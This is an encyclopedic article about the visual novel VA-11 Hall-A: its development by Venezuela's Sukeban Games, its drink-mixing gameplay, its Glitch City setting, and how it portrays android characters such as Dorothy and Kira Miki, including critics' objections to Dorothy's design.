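# VA-11 Hall-A and its android characters, the Lilim

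## How a Venezuelan studio made a bartending game, up to June 2016

*VA-11 Hall-A: Cyberpunk Bartender Action* is a visual novel, a game told mainly through text and character portraits. The player is Julianne "Jill" Stingray, a 27-year-old human woman who tends a small bar in Glitch City, a corporate-run city of the 2070s. Her customers include hackers, police officers, talking dogs and Lilim, the game's word for humanoid androids with minds of their own. The title reads as "Valhalla", the bar's nickname. A very small team at Sukeban Games, a studio from Venezuela, made the game. Christopher Ortiz designed and drew it, Fernando Damas wrote the script and the code, and Michael Kelly, working from the United States, composed the music. Ysbryd Games published it for Windows, macOS and Linux on 21 June 2016.

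### From a blog to a game jam

Ortiz and Damas met in college. Damas had moved between novels, comics and painting until then, and he recalled in a Sukeban Games post from around New Year 2023 that he had never thought of making video games before he met Ortiz. The two started a blog about anime and games, and for its first anniversary they made a short dating sim for their readers. Ortiz said in a September 2014 Siliconera interview, *VA-11 HALL-A Designer On How Japanese Cyberpunk Influenced The Game*, that this was when they decided to keep making games.

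The blog also had a mascot, a rebellious woman called Dana Zane, who later became Jill's boss in the game. Damas explained in PlayStation Blog's *VA-11 Hall-A Serves Up Drinks on PS4 May 2* that the partners wanted a company name to match her. They chose "sukeban", a Japanese word for the boss of a gang of delinquent girls.

Sources differ on when the studio began. Sukeban Games' *Factsheet*, its own press page, gives 2012. The fan-written *Sukeban Games* page on VA-11 Hall-Wiki puts the official founding in 2014 and adds that the group started as a blog. The studio's own date deserves more trust, and it fits the other evidence. Ortiz and Damas had made several small games before the 2014 jam, and Damas remembers Dana representing the group before it had its present name. Perhaps 2014 marks some formal step, but the wiki page does not explain what made it official.

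By early 2014 the pair had shelved an ambitious visual novel with at least thirty planned endings, and the press was ignoring their other projects. In 80.lv's *VA-11 HALL-A*, Ortiz described himself as being in a dire spot emotionally, just out of college in a worsening economy. Then he read about the Cyberpunk Jam, an event at which people quickly build small games around a shared theme. Cyberpunk is science fiction that pairs advanced technology with poverty and corporate power. Most of the other entries that Ortiz and Damas saw were about hackers or about detectives like Deckard, the hero of the film *Blade Runner*. The two got fed up with this and made the player a bartender instead. They also ignored the organisers' instruction to base the games on certain artwork.

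A bar was also quick to draw because it needed only one background and a set of character portraits. Ortiz spent the time he saved on making the characters blink, shift and move their lips. For music the team used existing tracks by Kelly, which sounded too different from one another to fit particular scenes, so they put them in a jukebox that the full game kept. According to Gaming Hell, a fan review site, the prototype ranked 23rd overall in the jam, but several websites listed it among the jam's best entries. Ortiz took this as evidence that at least a handful of people would want a longer version.

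### Two years of work

To tide those people over, the team made a side story called *Prologue*. In *DAILY VA-11 HALL-A 2022 #2* (2022), one of a series of Sukeban Games posts about the game's development, Damas dates the writing to April or May 2014. *Prologue* went on sale that August for \$4.99, which also covered the full game. The customers in the story work for a toy company run by talking corgis who refuse to hire other breeds. The joke relies on the Spanish word "raza", which means both "breed" and "race".

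In the prototype, the bartender was a man called Gillian, after the hero of the Japanese adventure game *Snatcher*. In the first *Prologue*, the character had no name. In Sukeban Games' *Daily VA-11 Hall-A 2022 #4* (2022), Damas explained that if the customers come and go and the bartender has no story, the audience has no one to get attached to. He knew this problem from *Bartender*, a manga about a man who mixes the right drink for each troubled guest, where a regular customer provides the continuity. Damas and Ortiz decided to turn Gillian into Jill and give her a life of her own.

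In September 2014 Ortiz still expected to release the full game that December, but it took eighteen months longer. Around the time of *Prologue*, the team moved from Ren'Py, a tool built for visual novels, to GameMaker Studio, a general-purpose one. Damas explains in Sukeban Games' *N1RV Ann-A Devlog 2* that console versions looked easier to make in GameMaker and that Ren'Py blurred the pixel art outside full-screen mode. After the move, the team had to program many basic functions themselves, and Damas barely knew how to program. He told the interviewer in EGM's *VA-11 Hall-A, N1RV Ann-A, and the Struggle to Create* that he put in every line break in the dialogue by hand because it hadn't occurred to him to write code to do it.

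Conditions in Venezuela also made development harder. Blackouts hit Damas's city throughout the project, and work stopped whenever the authorities had not announced them in time for the team to plan ahead. Venezuelan banks could not handle payments from foreign stores on reasonable terms, so Ortiz thought the team needed a foreign publisher. In God is Geek's *An Interview with Christopher Ortiz of Sukeban Games about VA-11 HALL-A*, he described the operation as "just two guys with cheap computers". An early advance from Ysbryd paid for the laptop Damas worked on.

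Damas wrote in a post by Sukeban Games (2022) that the content was complete by the end of 2015, and testing and proofreading took up the following months. He had wanted the story to open on Tuesday 13 December, because Tuesday the 13th is the unlucky day in Venezuela, and the delay happily meant that the date matched the real calendar in 2016. The team released a short statement with the last trailer, Sukeban Games' *final trailer2*, calling a release in Venezuela's climate at the time a miracle.

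### Drinks in place of dialogue choices

Most visual novels let the player choose the hero's lines from menus, and the plot branches on those choices. In *VA-11 Hall-A*, the player can't choose what Jill says and acts only by mixing drinks.

The player mixes drinks from five ingredients. Adelhyde is sweet, Bronson Extract has a bold taste, Flanergide is spicy, Powdered Delta was once a rat poison, and Karmotrine makes a drink alcoholic. The player looks up a drink in a recipe book, drags the ingredients into a mixer, adds ice or ages the drink if needed, and serves it. There is no time limit, and the player can empty the mixer and start again after a mistake. Most customers order by name, but some mention only a flavour, and others ask for something different from what they need. For example, a regular in low spirits may order something sweet but be better off with something strong.

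Correct orders earn Jill wages and tips, which she needs for rent and for small purchases that keep her focused at work. Ortiz thought of this as a high score that players pursue to keep Jill housed rather than to climb a leaderboard.

A scene from the demo that the studio showed in 2015 illustrates how a drink steers a conversation. The customer is Streaming-chan, a woman who broadcasts her whole life on the internet, including intimate moments. A strong drink makes her talk more freely, so Jill can pry personal information out of her, while a weak one leaves her guarded and the conversation goes elsewhere. The player chooses only how much alcohol to serve, not Jill's questions or attitude, and must choose before knowing what Streaming-chan would have revealed.

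The game uses a simple system to link drinks to dialogue, which Sukeban Games described in a development diary from about late 2018. When the player presses the "Serve" button, the program checks a script that matches the drink to a passage of dialogue. When that passage ends, the program checks the state of the game and either reopens the mixer, ends Jill's shift or goes to the next stretch of text. Damas wrote these links by hand, one order at a time. Even a small exception took extra work. For example, he needed a separate command to make the newspaper editor Donovan D. Dawson ask for another beer if Jill brings him only a regular one.

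Ortiz said in 2014 that the game would have at least seven endings, depending on how well the player got to know the characters, and that a player who knew a customer well would sense which drink suited the moment. The weakness of this design, as Ortiz conceded in The Escapist's *VA-11 HALL-A* (2019), is that the game gives little sign of when a drink matters. He said many players assumed they only had to follow the recipes and so missed parts of the story. Damas still defended the principle in an essay for the game's tenth anniversary. According to spilled.gg's *Fernando Damas marks 10 years of VA-11 HALL-A with a bittersweet retrospective* (2026), he argued that mixing drinks was the means of telling the story rather than decoration.

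### Glitch City

The player hardly sees the city. Almost everything happens at the bar, apart from scenes in Jill's apartment and a few shops. The player learns about the world outside from customers and from what Jill reads on her tablet before work. The most important sources on the tablet are The Augmented Eye, a news site, and danger/u/, an anonymous message board.

On the download page of the jam prototype, Sukeban Games described a world where corporations rule, every human carries nanomachines "designed to oppress them", and a force called the White Knights enforces the law. The studio added that the game is not about those people. A later press release, Ysbryd Games and Sukeban Games' *Xbox Game Pass for PC Gets Cyberpunk Visual Novel VA-11 HALL-A* (2020), describes a corrupt government that controls people through the nanomachines, constant food shortages, and a growing class of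 poor people who drink cheap chemical cocktails. The two descriptions differ somewhat on who is in charge.

The White Knights are police whom citizens fear about as much as they fear criminals. Sei, a regular at the bar, is an exception among them. When she was a child, one White Knight terrorised her and another rescued her, and she joined the force to help others as her rescuer had helped her.

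Nanomachines also explain why Sei's friend Stella has cat ears. Damas said in Sukeban Games' *Daily VA-11 Hall-A 2022 #22* (2022) that he and Ortiz first decided they wanted a catgirl, then asked why such a person would exist. They made the ears a side effect of an expensive treatment connected with the body's rejection of nanomachines. Rich parents, and parents who wanted to look rich, began buying the treatment just for the ears. The fashion passed, but the children still had ears that made them look rich, which makes them targets in their city.

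### What came from Venezuela

Damas was eight during the Venezuelan protests of April 2002, and he remembers sleeping on a mattress on the floor of his parents' room because the situation was so volatile. During new protests in 2014, early in the game's development, he hoped for a time that they would change something, and he felt guilty for staying at home while others died. In Sukeban Games' *Daily VA-11 Hall-A 2022 #10* (2022), he connected both feelings with the unrest in the game. Jill has to spend a night in the bar because of the unrest, but she treats it as one more nuisance and worries about feeding her cat. She stays indifferent until she thinks that Sei may be caught up in it. Damas recognised his own jadedness in her indifference, but he wanted the protesters of Glitch City to achieve something, so the White Knights are disbanded in the aftermath.

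He and Ortiz gave a broader account in Den of Geek's *Deconstructing VA-11 Hall-A’s Powerful Video Game Writing*, three months after the release. They said they had drawn on the corruption, crime and shortages around them, and had designed the news site and the message board partly to bring those problems into the game. They found Glitch City "kind of tame" compared with Venezuela, where a friend in San Cristóbal had fled his house across the rooftops to escape tear gas and bullets. They named the theme as happiness in the middle of disaster, a determination they saw in every Venezuelan.

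*VA11-Ha11a*, a January 2018 review in Caracas Chronicles, goes further and treats Glitch City as a thinly disguised Caracas, with the White Knights as the National Guard. On the first day, for example, Jill reads that new economic measures have set off another wave of emigration, and nobody in the bar thinks it worth mentioning. The Venezuelan reviewer half expected a doctor to come in and talk about the lack of medicine, or hungry children to ask for food, but neither happens, and no customer worries about the price of a drink. He took these omissions as a choice in favour of people who keep working and smiling in a half-functioning country, and he admired it.

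This account agrees with what the developers say about the game's mood, but it explains the setting too neatly. Ortiz speaks of a Venezuelan voice in a game with strong Japanese influences, and he gave Jill a Japanese-style apartment because he finds such rooms cosy. Damas modelled the city's mixed population on the Europeans, including his grandfather, who settled in Venezuela around the Second World War and whose descendants kept the names but lost the connection. Both developers say they did not set out to write satire. The game also leaves out the hunger in Venezuela, where they told Den of Geek that even people with money had trouble finding food. In Glitch City, scarcity shows mostly in the smell of the bar and the synthetic ingredients behind it.

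### People from the background

The decision to leave out heroes goes back to the first idea for the jam. Ortiz had noticed that ordinary people in cyberpunk stories serve as plot devices or casualties. He wanted the point of view of the man who serves Deckard noodles in *Blade Runner*. He thought a game suited such a person better than a film, because a game can turn the dull parts of a day, which films cut, into something to do.

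He and Damas built the cast from stock characters in Japanese animation. Stella began as the spoiled rich girl, and the hacker Alma as the woman whose family thinks she should have married by now. They then added habits, relatives and opinions, many borrowed from people they knew, until each character was more than a type. They also had some friendships already in place when the game begins, because they disliked games in which the player must earn every bit of affection.

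Ortiz and Damas applied the same rule to the androids. They called their aim "humanizing cyberpunk/sci-fi", and one of their examples was to show AIs as a settled part of society instead of the genre's usual "manufactured killers on standby". Dorothy, an android sex worker, was already a customer in the prototype. *Prologue* includes Deal, who runs errands for the corgis' toy company and, as Damas puts it, just happens to be a Lilim.

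## What the Lilim are and how Glitch City treats them

Players of the finished game learn what a Lilim is in pieces, like everything else about the city. Gaming Hell praised the writing for this restraint, which fits how Stella's cat ears were created, with the ears coming first and the explanation later. In his Sukeban Games post on worldbuilding, Damas imagines a species of lizard people living among modern humans. He adds that a writer who keeps getting sidetracked by how the two sides made peace should make that the story.

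Damas and Ortiz reveal how humans came to live with androids only in scattered details, through bar conversations set over a few weeks in December. Fans have done most of the collecting, on wikis that do not always agree with one another.

### Models, quirks and names

The word "Lilim" comes from Jewish folklore, where it means night spirits descended from the demon Lilith. In *Ep.2*, a post on EA's forum about recreating the game's cast in *The Sims 4*, a player writes that the androids' AI derives from an earlier AI named Lilith. That would fit the folklore, but the player cites no scene or interview as a source.

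Lilim look nearly human. All those who appear have very pale skin, according to the VA-11 Hall-A Wiki, and newer models have complete human anatomy, according to the fan wiki TV Tropes. Pale skin doesn't reliably identify a Lilim, though, because Betty, the corgis' vet, is human and just as pale. Dorothy is more obviously artificial, with gaps between the segments of her fingers and a head she can remove without harm. Lilim can also change their appearance. Dorothy's friend Nightingale gave himself fur and a wolf-like face.

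Each Lilim belongs to a model class. Dorothy is a DFC-72 with the number 24601, and the pop singer *Kira* Miki is a King-class CH1A. At least some of these codes are jokes, so they shouldn't be treated as a manufacturer's catalogue. Dorothy's number is Jean Valjean's prisoner number in *Les Misérables*, and the developers took Miki's model name from Azusa, a singer in the Japanese game series *The Idolmaster*.

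According to the wiki, Miki was "deployed" two years before the story begins, a word normally used for software or soldiers. In those two years she has appeared on variety shows and started a solo career, so she can't have had anything like a human childhood. She does, however, have a birthday on 3 September, which Sukeban Games marked with a post about her.

Every Lilim is programmed with a random quirk. Dorothy's is a terror of dogs and chinchillas. When she walks into the bar and sees Rad Shiba, a customer who is a dog, she breaks off her usual grand entrance and screams. Her fear of chinchillas is even odder because, as she and Jill both point out, the species is extinct by the 2070s. TV Tropes describes these traits as fears, while the VA-11 Hall-A Wiki uses the broader word "quirk", and neither gives a reason for them. They make good comedy, and they may make each android easier to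 tell from others of the same model. But they also mean that a manufacturer can give a thinking being a lifelong phobia for no stated purpose, and nobody at the bar seems shocked by this.

A Lilim's legal name can differ from the name she works under. Miki is legally Michelle Kingston, and Dorothy Haze is legally Rebecca Dorothy Willow Graem. Damas, who believes strongly in the power of names, wrote in his worldbuilding post that learning some characters' full names is meant to have an impact. Dorothy gives hers during a conversation about her home life. A player who has known her only by a stage name, and perhaps a model code, may be a little shocked to learn that she has a surname and two middle names.

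### Backups and duplicates

According to TV Tropes, a server keeps a copy of each Lilim's mind and transfers it automatically to a new body when the old one fails. Lilim therefore have trouble imagining their own mortality. Dorothy says they do fear death when it looks permanent. Jill also remembers talking to a Lilim from before these backups existed. He was in his last moments and terrified because he would leave nothing behind.

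That memory affects how one reads the Lilim's general cheerfulness. They are calm about accidents because of infrastructure, and a Lilim without it was as frightened as a human would be.

If Dorothy ever meets another DFC-72 with the number 24601, she has "the legal right to put it out of commission", according to a quotation in the VA-11 Hall-A Wiki. The wiki does not connect this rule with the backups, but they may be related. A mind that can move between bodies could presumably run in two at once, leaving two androids with equal claims to one name and one home. A duplicate could also result from a forged serial number.

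The rule protects Dorothy as a person, on the assumption that there should be only one of her, but it treats her copy as an object, even though the copy might think and feel exactly as she does. No human has a comparable right over an identical twin. The duplicate would have the same model and number as Dorothy, so on the face of it she could claim the same right against Dorothy, and the law would favour whoever acted first. Damas and Ortiz may well have intended only a throwaway joke about serial numbers, but this is one of the few legal rules about Lilim that anyone in the game states outright.

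### Rights in Glitch City

Glitch City is known as a forerunner in social advances for non-humans, above all for Lilim, though it is unclear how far ahead it is. One TV Tropes entry calls it the only city-state in the world that has granted Lilim full autonomy. Another on the same page calls it one of the few places where the law treats them as sentient. The weaker claim is safer because neither entry quotes any dialogue. Conversations in the bar imply that Lilim elsewhere live under more restrictions, though these are easing.

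In daily life the Lilim's autonomy looks real. Dorothy and Miki have careers, and Miki has her own home and a relationship with her producer. Dorothy turns down clients whose requests she objects to. She and Jill discuss the Three Laws of Robotics, science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rules that robots must not harm humans, must obey them and otherwise preserve themselves. Dorothy finds it ridiculous to bind AIs to artificial laws once they are advanced enough to be self-aware.

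Dorothy is not quite an independent adult, however. She lives with a guardian, a woman she sometimes calls mom, and dislikes it when her guardian treats her like a kid. It is unclear from the wiki whether the law requires a Lilim to have a guardian or whether the two of them simply became a family. If a Lilim needed a guardian's permission to work or sign a lease, "full autonomy" would be an exaggeration. Miki's wiki entry mentions a producer and a fan club but no guardian, which is some evidence against such a requirement.

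According to VA-11 Hall-Wiki's *Glitch City*, people call the city "The guinea pig of the world" because of its advanced technology and because big companies experiment on the population with little concern for it. The mayor is mostly a puppet of the Zaibatsu Corporation. A city that allows such experiments might well be the first to try free androids too. The wiki's account doesn't attribute the Lilim's rights to a campaign or a court case, so it is at least possible that they began as another experiment.

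### The AI Reformation Program

The clearest experiment of this kind is the AI Reformation Program for AIs that have gone rogue. Glitch City is the program's centre, and AIs that have committed offences elsewhere can end up there. On arrival, the AI's mind is put into a service device, such as a delivery drone or a street cleaner, and it then works among the public. The program has a success rate of 88%.

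The wiki entry doesn't define success. It could mean that the AI committed no further offence, served out its term, or merely delivered the parcels. At an 88% success rate, about one AI in eight fails, and the program has these AIs working in the street and at people's doorsteps. Many citizens are uneasy that the drone with their package may be "doing time for murder". As the wiki's editors report it, they worry about their own safety, and nobody asks what it is like for a mind to spend its days cleaning streets.

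Gaming Hell's reviewer mentions the program alongside the advances for Lilim as a further sign of the city's progress. This view has some merit, because an authority that tries to reform a dangerous AI assumes that the AI can change and is worth the trouble. But the program also gets free labour out of its inmates, and the joke about doing time treats their work as a prison sentence.

Dorothy may be referring to the same practice in a line quoted at the top of her VA-11 Hall-A Wiki page: "They would put my mind on a vacuum cleaner for three years!" However, the wiki gives no context for the line, and its account of the program does not list vacuum cleaners among the devices. The line is best read as a sign that Dorothy knows of some such penalty and fears it. If she does mean the program, then it applies to Lilim with legal names and homes as well as to rogue AIs from abroad, and three years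 would be the only sentence length on record.

Not every mind in a service machine is a convict. Dorothy is friends with a vending machine called Lawrence. TV Tropes also describes a talkative vending machine outside the bar, perhaps the same one, which carries a taser and attacks anyone who disagrees with its opinions on jazz. Nothing suggests that it is serving a sentence. Glitch City evidently has machines with minds at every level, from pop stars to drinks dispensers, and people chat with them all. This makes the program's punishment harder to judge, because some minds may live happily in such bodies, even though the program's inmates did not choose theirs.

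### Talking dogs and their android caretaker

*Prologue* is the best place to see a Lilim at work. In it, the corgis' toy company books the whole bar for a few nights. MoeGamer's *Where Everybody Knows Your Name is “Bartender”* (2014) describes the bartender's surprise that most of the guests are dogs with voice boxes. Deal, a Lilim who is very fond of corgis, supervises them at first, and Betty joins him later.

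The company's dog breeds squabble among themselves, and some of the corgis resent other dogs for trying to take their jobs. They repeat what humans say when discriminating against one another, and MoeGamer's reviewer thought this exposed how ridiculous irrational prejudice is. The joke works because the player can't see any difference between the dogs that would justify the fuss. It also avoids making the Lilim stand in for an oppressed human minority, as androids often do in science fiction, because the dogs direct their contempt at each other and not at Deal, who supervises the party.

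Betty's prejudice is instead a moral objection to augmentation, the surgical improvement of the human body. The same reviewer treated her attitude as another case of irrational resentment, but Damas takes it more seriously. In a Sukeban Games post for her birthday, he explained that some of her college friends had gone to a shady operator to have their hands enhanced, much as people now get tattoos or cosmetic surgery. He thought she was right that such surgery lets people get better at things just by paying. But he also acknowledged the question of whether an artificial arm counts as an enhancement for someone who has lost a real one.

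Damas disliked his first version of the argument. In the original *Prologue*, Betty raised the subject herself, and he felt he was slapping the player with a rant. In the remake, she comes to it through an offhand remark, which he found more bearable. He prefers to let characters argue as people with their own opinions, because otherwise the writing becomes a thinly disguised manifesto. Betty knows her view is opinionated, but she can't help feeling strongly about it.

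Damas doesn't spell out the irony that Betty, who disapproves of artificial hands, spends her evenings with Deal, a friend whose whole body is artificial. This is not quite a contradiction, since Deal never had a natural body to improve on and did not buy his abilities to get ahead of anyone. But Betty worries about where the human body ends without once treating Deal as part of the problem, which shows how accepted the Lilim are.

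Damas built the pair as opposites. Deal, the android, is collected, more or less rational and almost stoic, while Betty, the human, is emotional. Deal is close to the stereotype of the unfeeling robot, but also has plenty of silly moments. Louis P (2017), in *Yuri Visual Novel VA-11 HALL-A*, compared the two to a Japanese comic double act of fool and straight man, and noted that they do not keep to fixed roles. He enjoyed their friendship, which is not romantic, and was relieved whenever they came in, because their story lacks the heavy drama of other customers' lives.

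They appear only briefly in the full game. In another Sukeban Games post, Damas compared them to the main characters of a different product dropping by to say hello, and said he felt no need to develop them further. Deal is therefore less developed than Dorothy, but he may be the clearest example of the developers' aim to show AIs as a settled part of society. He has a job, a friend and an embarrassing enthusiasm, and his character doesn't depend on a tragedy about being a machine. Damas also mentioned in the post that some players had believed the nameless bartender of the first *Prologue* was an android. He put this down to people talking without thinking, but the mistake is easy to make in a bar where androids and humans talk so alike.

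### Ordinary people with other priorities

Damas intended Lilim to differ from humans in more than their bodies. He wrote in a Sukeban Games post about *Kira* Miki that he wanted them to "follow a different set of priorities than humans" and to depart from normal logic just enough to seem to live in a different reality from everyone else. Miki, who thinks no ill of people who break into her home, was his first attempt to develop this idea further.

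If Miki was the first attempt, the principle probably does not apply equally to all Lilim. Damas had already written Dorothy into the jam prototype and Deal into *Prologue*, and he says Miki owes much to a concert he attended in November 2014, months after *Prologue* came out. The game thus contains two ideas of what an android is. Being a Lilim is incidental to Deal's character, while Miki has values that are hard for a human to share. Dorothy falls between them. She worries about her family as a human would, but when the hacker Alma explains how to break into a company's database, Dorothy hears innuendo throughout, because that is how such talk sounds to Lilim.

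These differences make the Lilim less like people only if being a person means wanting what humans want. The game's regulars don't apply that test to one another. They treat Dorothy's reaction to Alma as a funny and slightly embarrassing fact about a friend. Damas takes a similar view of real machines. He does not rule out that one could become sentient or create things, but he thinks it would be silly to conclude that human artists were then obsolete, which to him would be like giving up writing because somebody else writes better.

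The forced service of rogue AIs is the more serious difficulty. Glitch City accepts Lilim as neighbours as long as they behave, but it can punish Lilim and other AIs in a way that ordinary people do not face, by changing their bodies. Human societies also lock up murderers and make prisoners work, so punishment alone does not show that a city regards someone as property. But a human prisoner remains recognisable, and visitors can talk to her. An AI in the program looks like municipal equipment, so a passer-by cannot know who is inside or whether the sentence is just.

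## Dorothy and *Kira* Miki, two androids and their work

Dorothy and *Kira* Miki both first visit the bar on 14 December, the second day of the story. According to the order lists in the VA-11 Hall-A Wiki, Dorothy returns seven times before the year ends and Miki only once, on 29 December. Dorothy is a sex worker and Miki is a pop star, and both earn a living by being what somebody else wants. Damas and Ortiz say more about android labour through these two than through any other Lilim.

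### Dorothy at work

Dorothy is 24 and likes her job. She talks about it readily and with pride, usually to Jill and once to Streaming-chan. Although she takes off her own limbs for maintenance, she refuses any client who wants to act out mutilation, because she couldn't defend herself without limbs. About half of these requests also come with a violent story, which she won't take part in either.

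Dorothy backs up her refusals with weapons. Sei remarks that Dorothy's modified fingers can fire bullets. The guns are illegal, but Dorothy wants to be able to defend herself if a client becomes threatening. Vice's *How 'VA-11 Hall-A' Portrays Sex Work in a New Light* reads this as Dorothy caring more about her safety than about the law. That seems right, and it qualifies the city's reputation for android rights, since Dorothy may be free to refuse a client but doesn't rely on anyone else to enforce her refusal.

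Dorothy has friends outside her job, including a jazz pianist and a drag queen called Nadeera, who runs an animal shelter. Dorothy sometimes helps there, even though she is terrified of dogs. When Jill is feeling low, Dorothy gives up a day's work to keep her company overnight and charges her only the price of a can of soda.

Dorothy also visits an orphanage to play with the children, and somebody there once almost adopted her. She enjoys the visits so much that she dreams of working with children, perhaps as a teacher, a nurse or a paediatrician. Nothing suggests that the city keeps Lilim out of such jobs, and Deal's job at the toy company shows that they can do ordinary office work. Dorothy seems to see changing jobs as something for later, and she doesn't say she feels trapped in her current work.

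Damas told Vice that if Dorothy were a nurse, she would be the same person, but her stories would be about her patients. He wanted her to be playful, passionate about her work and quick to hug people she cares about. For the full game, he and Ortiz expanded her story by building on her existence as a sentient AI and her relationship with her guardian.

### Standing in for a daughter

When Jill first serves her in the story, Dorothy is in a good mood because she finished a job the day before. Ingram, a grumpy regular, pays her once a year to act as his daughter, which she treats as work.

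Dorothy's home life resembles her job closely enough to trouble her. She moved in with her guardian soon after the guardian's daughter died, and she fears that she is filling the daughter's place. She also worries that her presence saddens her guardian by reminding the woman of her daughter. Jill can advise Dorothy to talk to her guardian about it.

Ingram and Dorothy both know that he is paying for a performance and that it will end. Dorothy's guardian hasn't asked her to perform, so Dorothy can't tell whether she is performing, and she can't go home afterwards because she is already at home. She already dislikes being treated like a child, and it must feel worse if the treatment was meant for another child.

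A human foster child could share Dorothy's fear of being a stand-in at home, and the story would work without any science fiction. But as a Lilim, Dorothy is used to the idea that one individual may stand in for another, because people can order an android by model and the law even lets her destroy a duplicate of herself.

Dorothy's remarks about the death strongly hint that the daughter was Anna Graem. According to Hardcore Gaming 101, a site that reviews older and unusual games, Anna is a girl only Jill can see. She appears mostly in television static and begins speaking to Jill again in the last week of the story. The player thus gets to know the daughter Dorothy thinks she has replaced and can see how little the two have in common, a chance Dorothy never gets.

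### The order on 24 December

Dorothy is usually cheerful, but she has spells of depression that come from solipsism, the fear that she is the only thing that exists. During them she stares into space and stops responding as she usually does. In the second half of the game this becomes a crisis, and she wonders whether the world around her is real or simulated. Jill helps by talking about her own experiences.

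At home Dorothy worries about what is in her guardian's mind, but in her bad spells she doubts that any other minds exist. Humans have had this doubt for centuries, but a Lilim may find it harder to dismiss because she has a backup, and so knows that her mind can be separated from her surroundings. Vice also noted the irony of a video game character asking whether her world is a simulation.

On 24 December, Dorothy orders a Sugar Rush, one of the sweet drinks she prefers. If Jill serves it, she fills the order correctly and the conversation continues, but the player must serve a Piano Woman instead to unlock Dorothy's ending.

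The order misleads players who know Dorothy's tastes. Kill Screen's *VA-11 Hall-A is how you do modern cyberpunk* describes learning that Dorothy always wanted something very sweet, like a Sugar Rush. A player who has learned this and does as Dorothy asks will miss the ending. Ortiz had promised that attentive players would sense the right drink, but to do so here they have to notice that Dorothy's usual taste doesn't fit the evening. This is a good idea for a scene about a woman who is always cheerful at work. It also clearly shows the weakness Ortiz later admitted, because the game doesn't penalise players for serving the Sugar Rush and many will never learn that they had a choice.

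### Independence, and who gave it to her

In *VA-11 HA-LL-A, where the everyday people of cyberpunk dystopia go*, a pre-release interview with Kill Screen, Ortiz and Damas explained why they made Dorothy, a sex worker, one of their main characters. Ortiz said that she represents "a unique kind of independence". He complained that sex workers in films and games seem to appear only when the writer wants an edgy character to make the story feel mature. Damas added that he and Ortiz wanted no shock value and no tragic past to explain her. She does the work because she likes it, and he didn't think this made her any less human. They also told Vice that they had avoided making her bitter or a victim.

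Several critics thought they had succeeded. Kill Screen's reviewer found Dorothy refreshing compared with the victims in other works, and thought the game showed sex work as a woman's own choice. Katherine Cross, in Game Developer's *Sukeban Games' beguiling VA-11 Hall-A makes cyberpunk sexy*, praised the game for treating sex as an ordinary part of life, with humour and without leering, though she thought some of the women's talk about their bodies sounded as if a man had written it. The Vice article also quotes a webcam model, Elizabeth Smith, who says that for some people sex work is just a job and that games mostly show violence against those who do it. Her quoted comments support the developers' complaint about other games, but none are about Dorothy.

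Dorothy was manufactured, which complicates the case for her independence. In The Mary Sue's *Directionless on the Road to Independence* (2016), Ana Valens describes her as a robot essentially programmed for sexual pleasure and partly connects her existential crisis to this. If Valens is right, "she likes it" explains less than Damas hoped, because a manufacturer that can give Dorothy a lifelong terror of chinchillas could presumably also make her like the work it intended for her.

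Valens may overstate the programming. She cites no scene in which Dorothy says she was built for the job, and the only trait the wiki describes as programmed is Dorothy's fear of animals. Humans don't choose their temperaments either, and nobody thinks a born extrovert is unfree because she enjoys selling things. Whether Dorothy can act against her preferences or develop new ones matters more. She refuses clients, gives up a day's pay for a friend and imagines a different career, which would be odd in a product designed only to please customers. The evidence favours Ortiz, but it doesn't show who made Dorothy or what they wanted from her.

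### The objection to her design

Ortiz told Siliconera that some players of the prototype "got the creeps from" Dorothy, while others praised her characterisation. Damas, whose favourite character was Dorothy, enjoyed the range of reactions.

The serious objection is that Ortiz drew an adult sex worker with a body like a child's. Her working name, Dorothy Haze, strengthens this objection because it alludes to Dolores Haze, the twelve-year-old whom a middle-aged man abuses in Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Lolita*. Even Kill Screen's interviewer, who liked the character, described her as a child. The fullest published criticism is *Slow Night*, an essay by gamer_152 on the games site Giant Bomb. *Slow Night* grants that Dorothy is mentally an adult and so is not equivalent to an exploited child, but it criticizes the game for acknowledging that some of her clients want a child while keeping the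 tone light and never suggesting that this might be wrong.

This criticism is sound, and Dorothy's independence doesn't answer it. Her freedom to refuse clients affects whether they wrong her, but it doesn't change what they want or explain why the developers treat it as comedy. Kill Screen's reviewer and Cross praise the handling of sex without mentioning how young Dorothy looks, so their praise doesn't answer the criticism either. The setting also leaves her design unexplained. Her appearance comes with her model, so a company in this world decided to sell androids who look this young. According to gamer_152, all the characters are comfortable with her, so nobody at the bar asks why.

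Neither developer seems to have replied to gamer_152 directly. The nearest thing to an answer is what Damas told Vice about his early doubts. He was unsure about writing a sex worker who looked like a young girl and resembled the little-sister type of Japanese animation. For the first time, he felt what he called a "writing wall", a line he instinctively thought he shouldn't cross. He crossed it because he had seen authors and whole art forms grow by crossing lines, and he said that tearing down such walls fuelled at least 60% of the writing.

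This explains why he went ahead, but it is a weak defence. Some lines are worth crossing and others aren't, and a writer can't tell which by appealing to the growth of the medium. In 2019 Ortiz gave The Escapist a more modest account of how they wrote about sex in general. He said the hard part was losing the fear of getting things wrong, and that they would try something and fix it next time if needed. He was glad that players had mostly received this side of the script well. Three years later, Damas wrote in Sukeban Games' *Daily VA-11 Hall-A 2022 #3* (2022) that the many risks they took with Dorothy were still paying off.

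### *Kira* Miki and the role she can't leave

*Kira* Miki stops at the bar on her way to a concert and asks for tea. The bar doesn't normally stock it, so the player must either have bought Mulan Tea before the shift or serve a drink called Sunshine Cloud instead. Jill stumbles over Miki's name, and Miki gets everyone in the room to chant it, including people who weren't part of the conversation.

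A player who serves Miki only tea and correct orders will see her as a very nice celebrity. But if Jill gets her drunk, Miki says that "*Kira* Miki" began as an artist's name, a part she played, and that she has put so much into it that she no longer remembers what she was like before. She doesn't ask for help. She says most people need something to hold on to, and many of them hold on to her. She considers it her duty to give them songs that make life worth living, and she thinks their happiness is worth losing her identity for.

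Damas got this speech from an older idea. In the post about Miki on the Sukeban Games site, he recalls planning a variation on the "bitter idol", a stock character who is fed up with show business. His version would be bitter like Batman and carry on for her fans. He couldn't make a whole customer out of the idea until he saw the Spanish band La Oreja de Van Gogh in November 2014, at their first concert in Venezuela in ten years. The audience waited in the cold and rain, and the fan club started singing before the band did. During the encore, the shopping mall hosting the concert cut the power. Damas, who comes from a family of musicians, put the warmth of that night into Miki and then realised he could fit the Batman idea in too.

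The origin of the speech helps explain why the game portrays her admiringly. Damas had just seen what a concert could do for people in what he called a crumbling country. That audience would not have thought a singer foolish for giving up something of herself.

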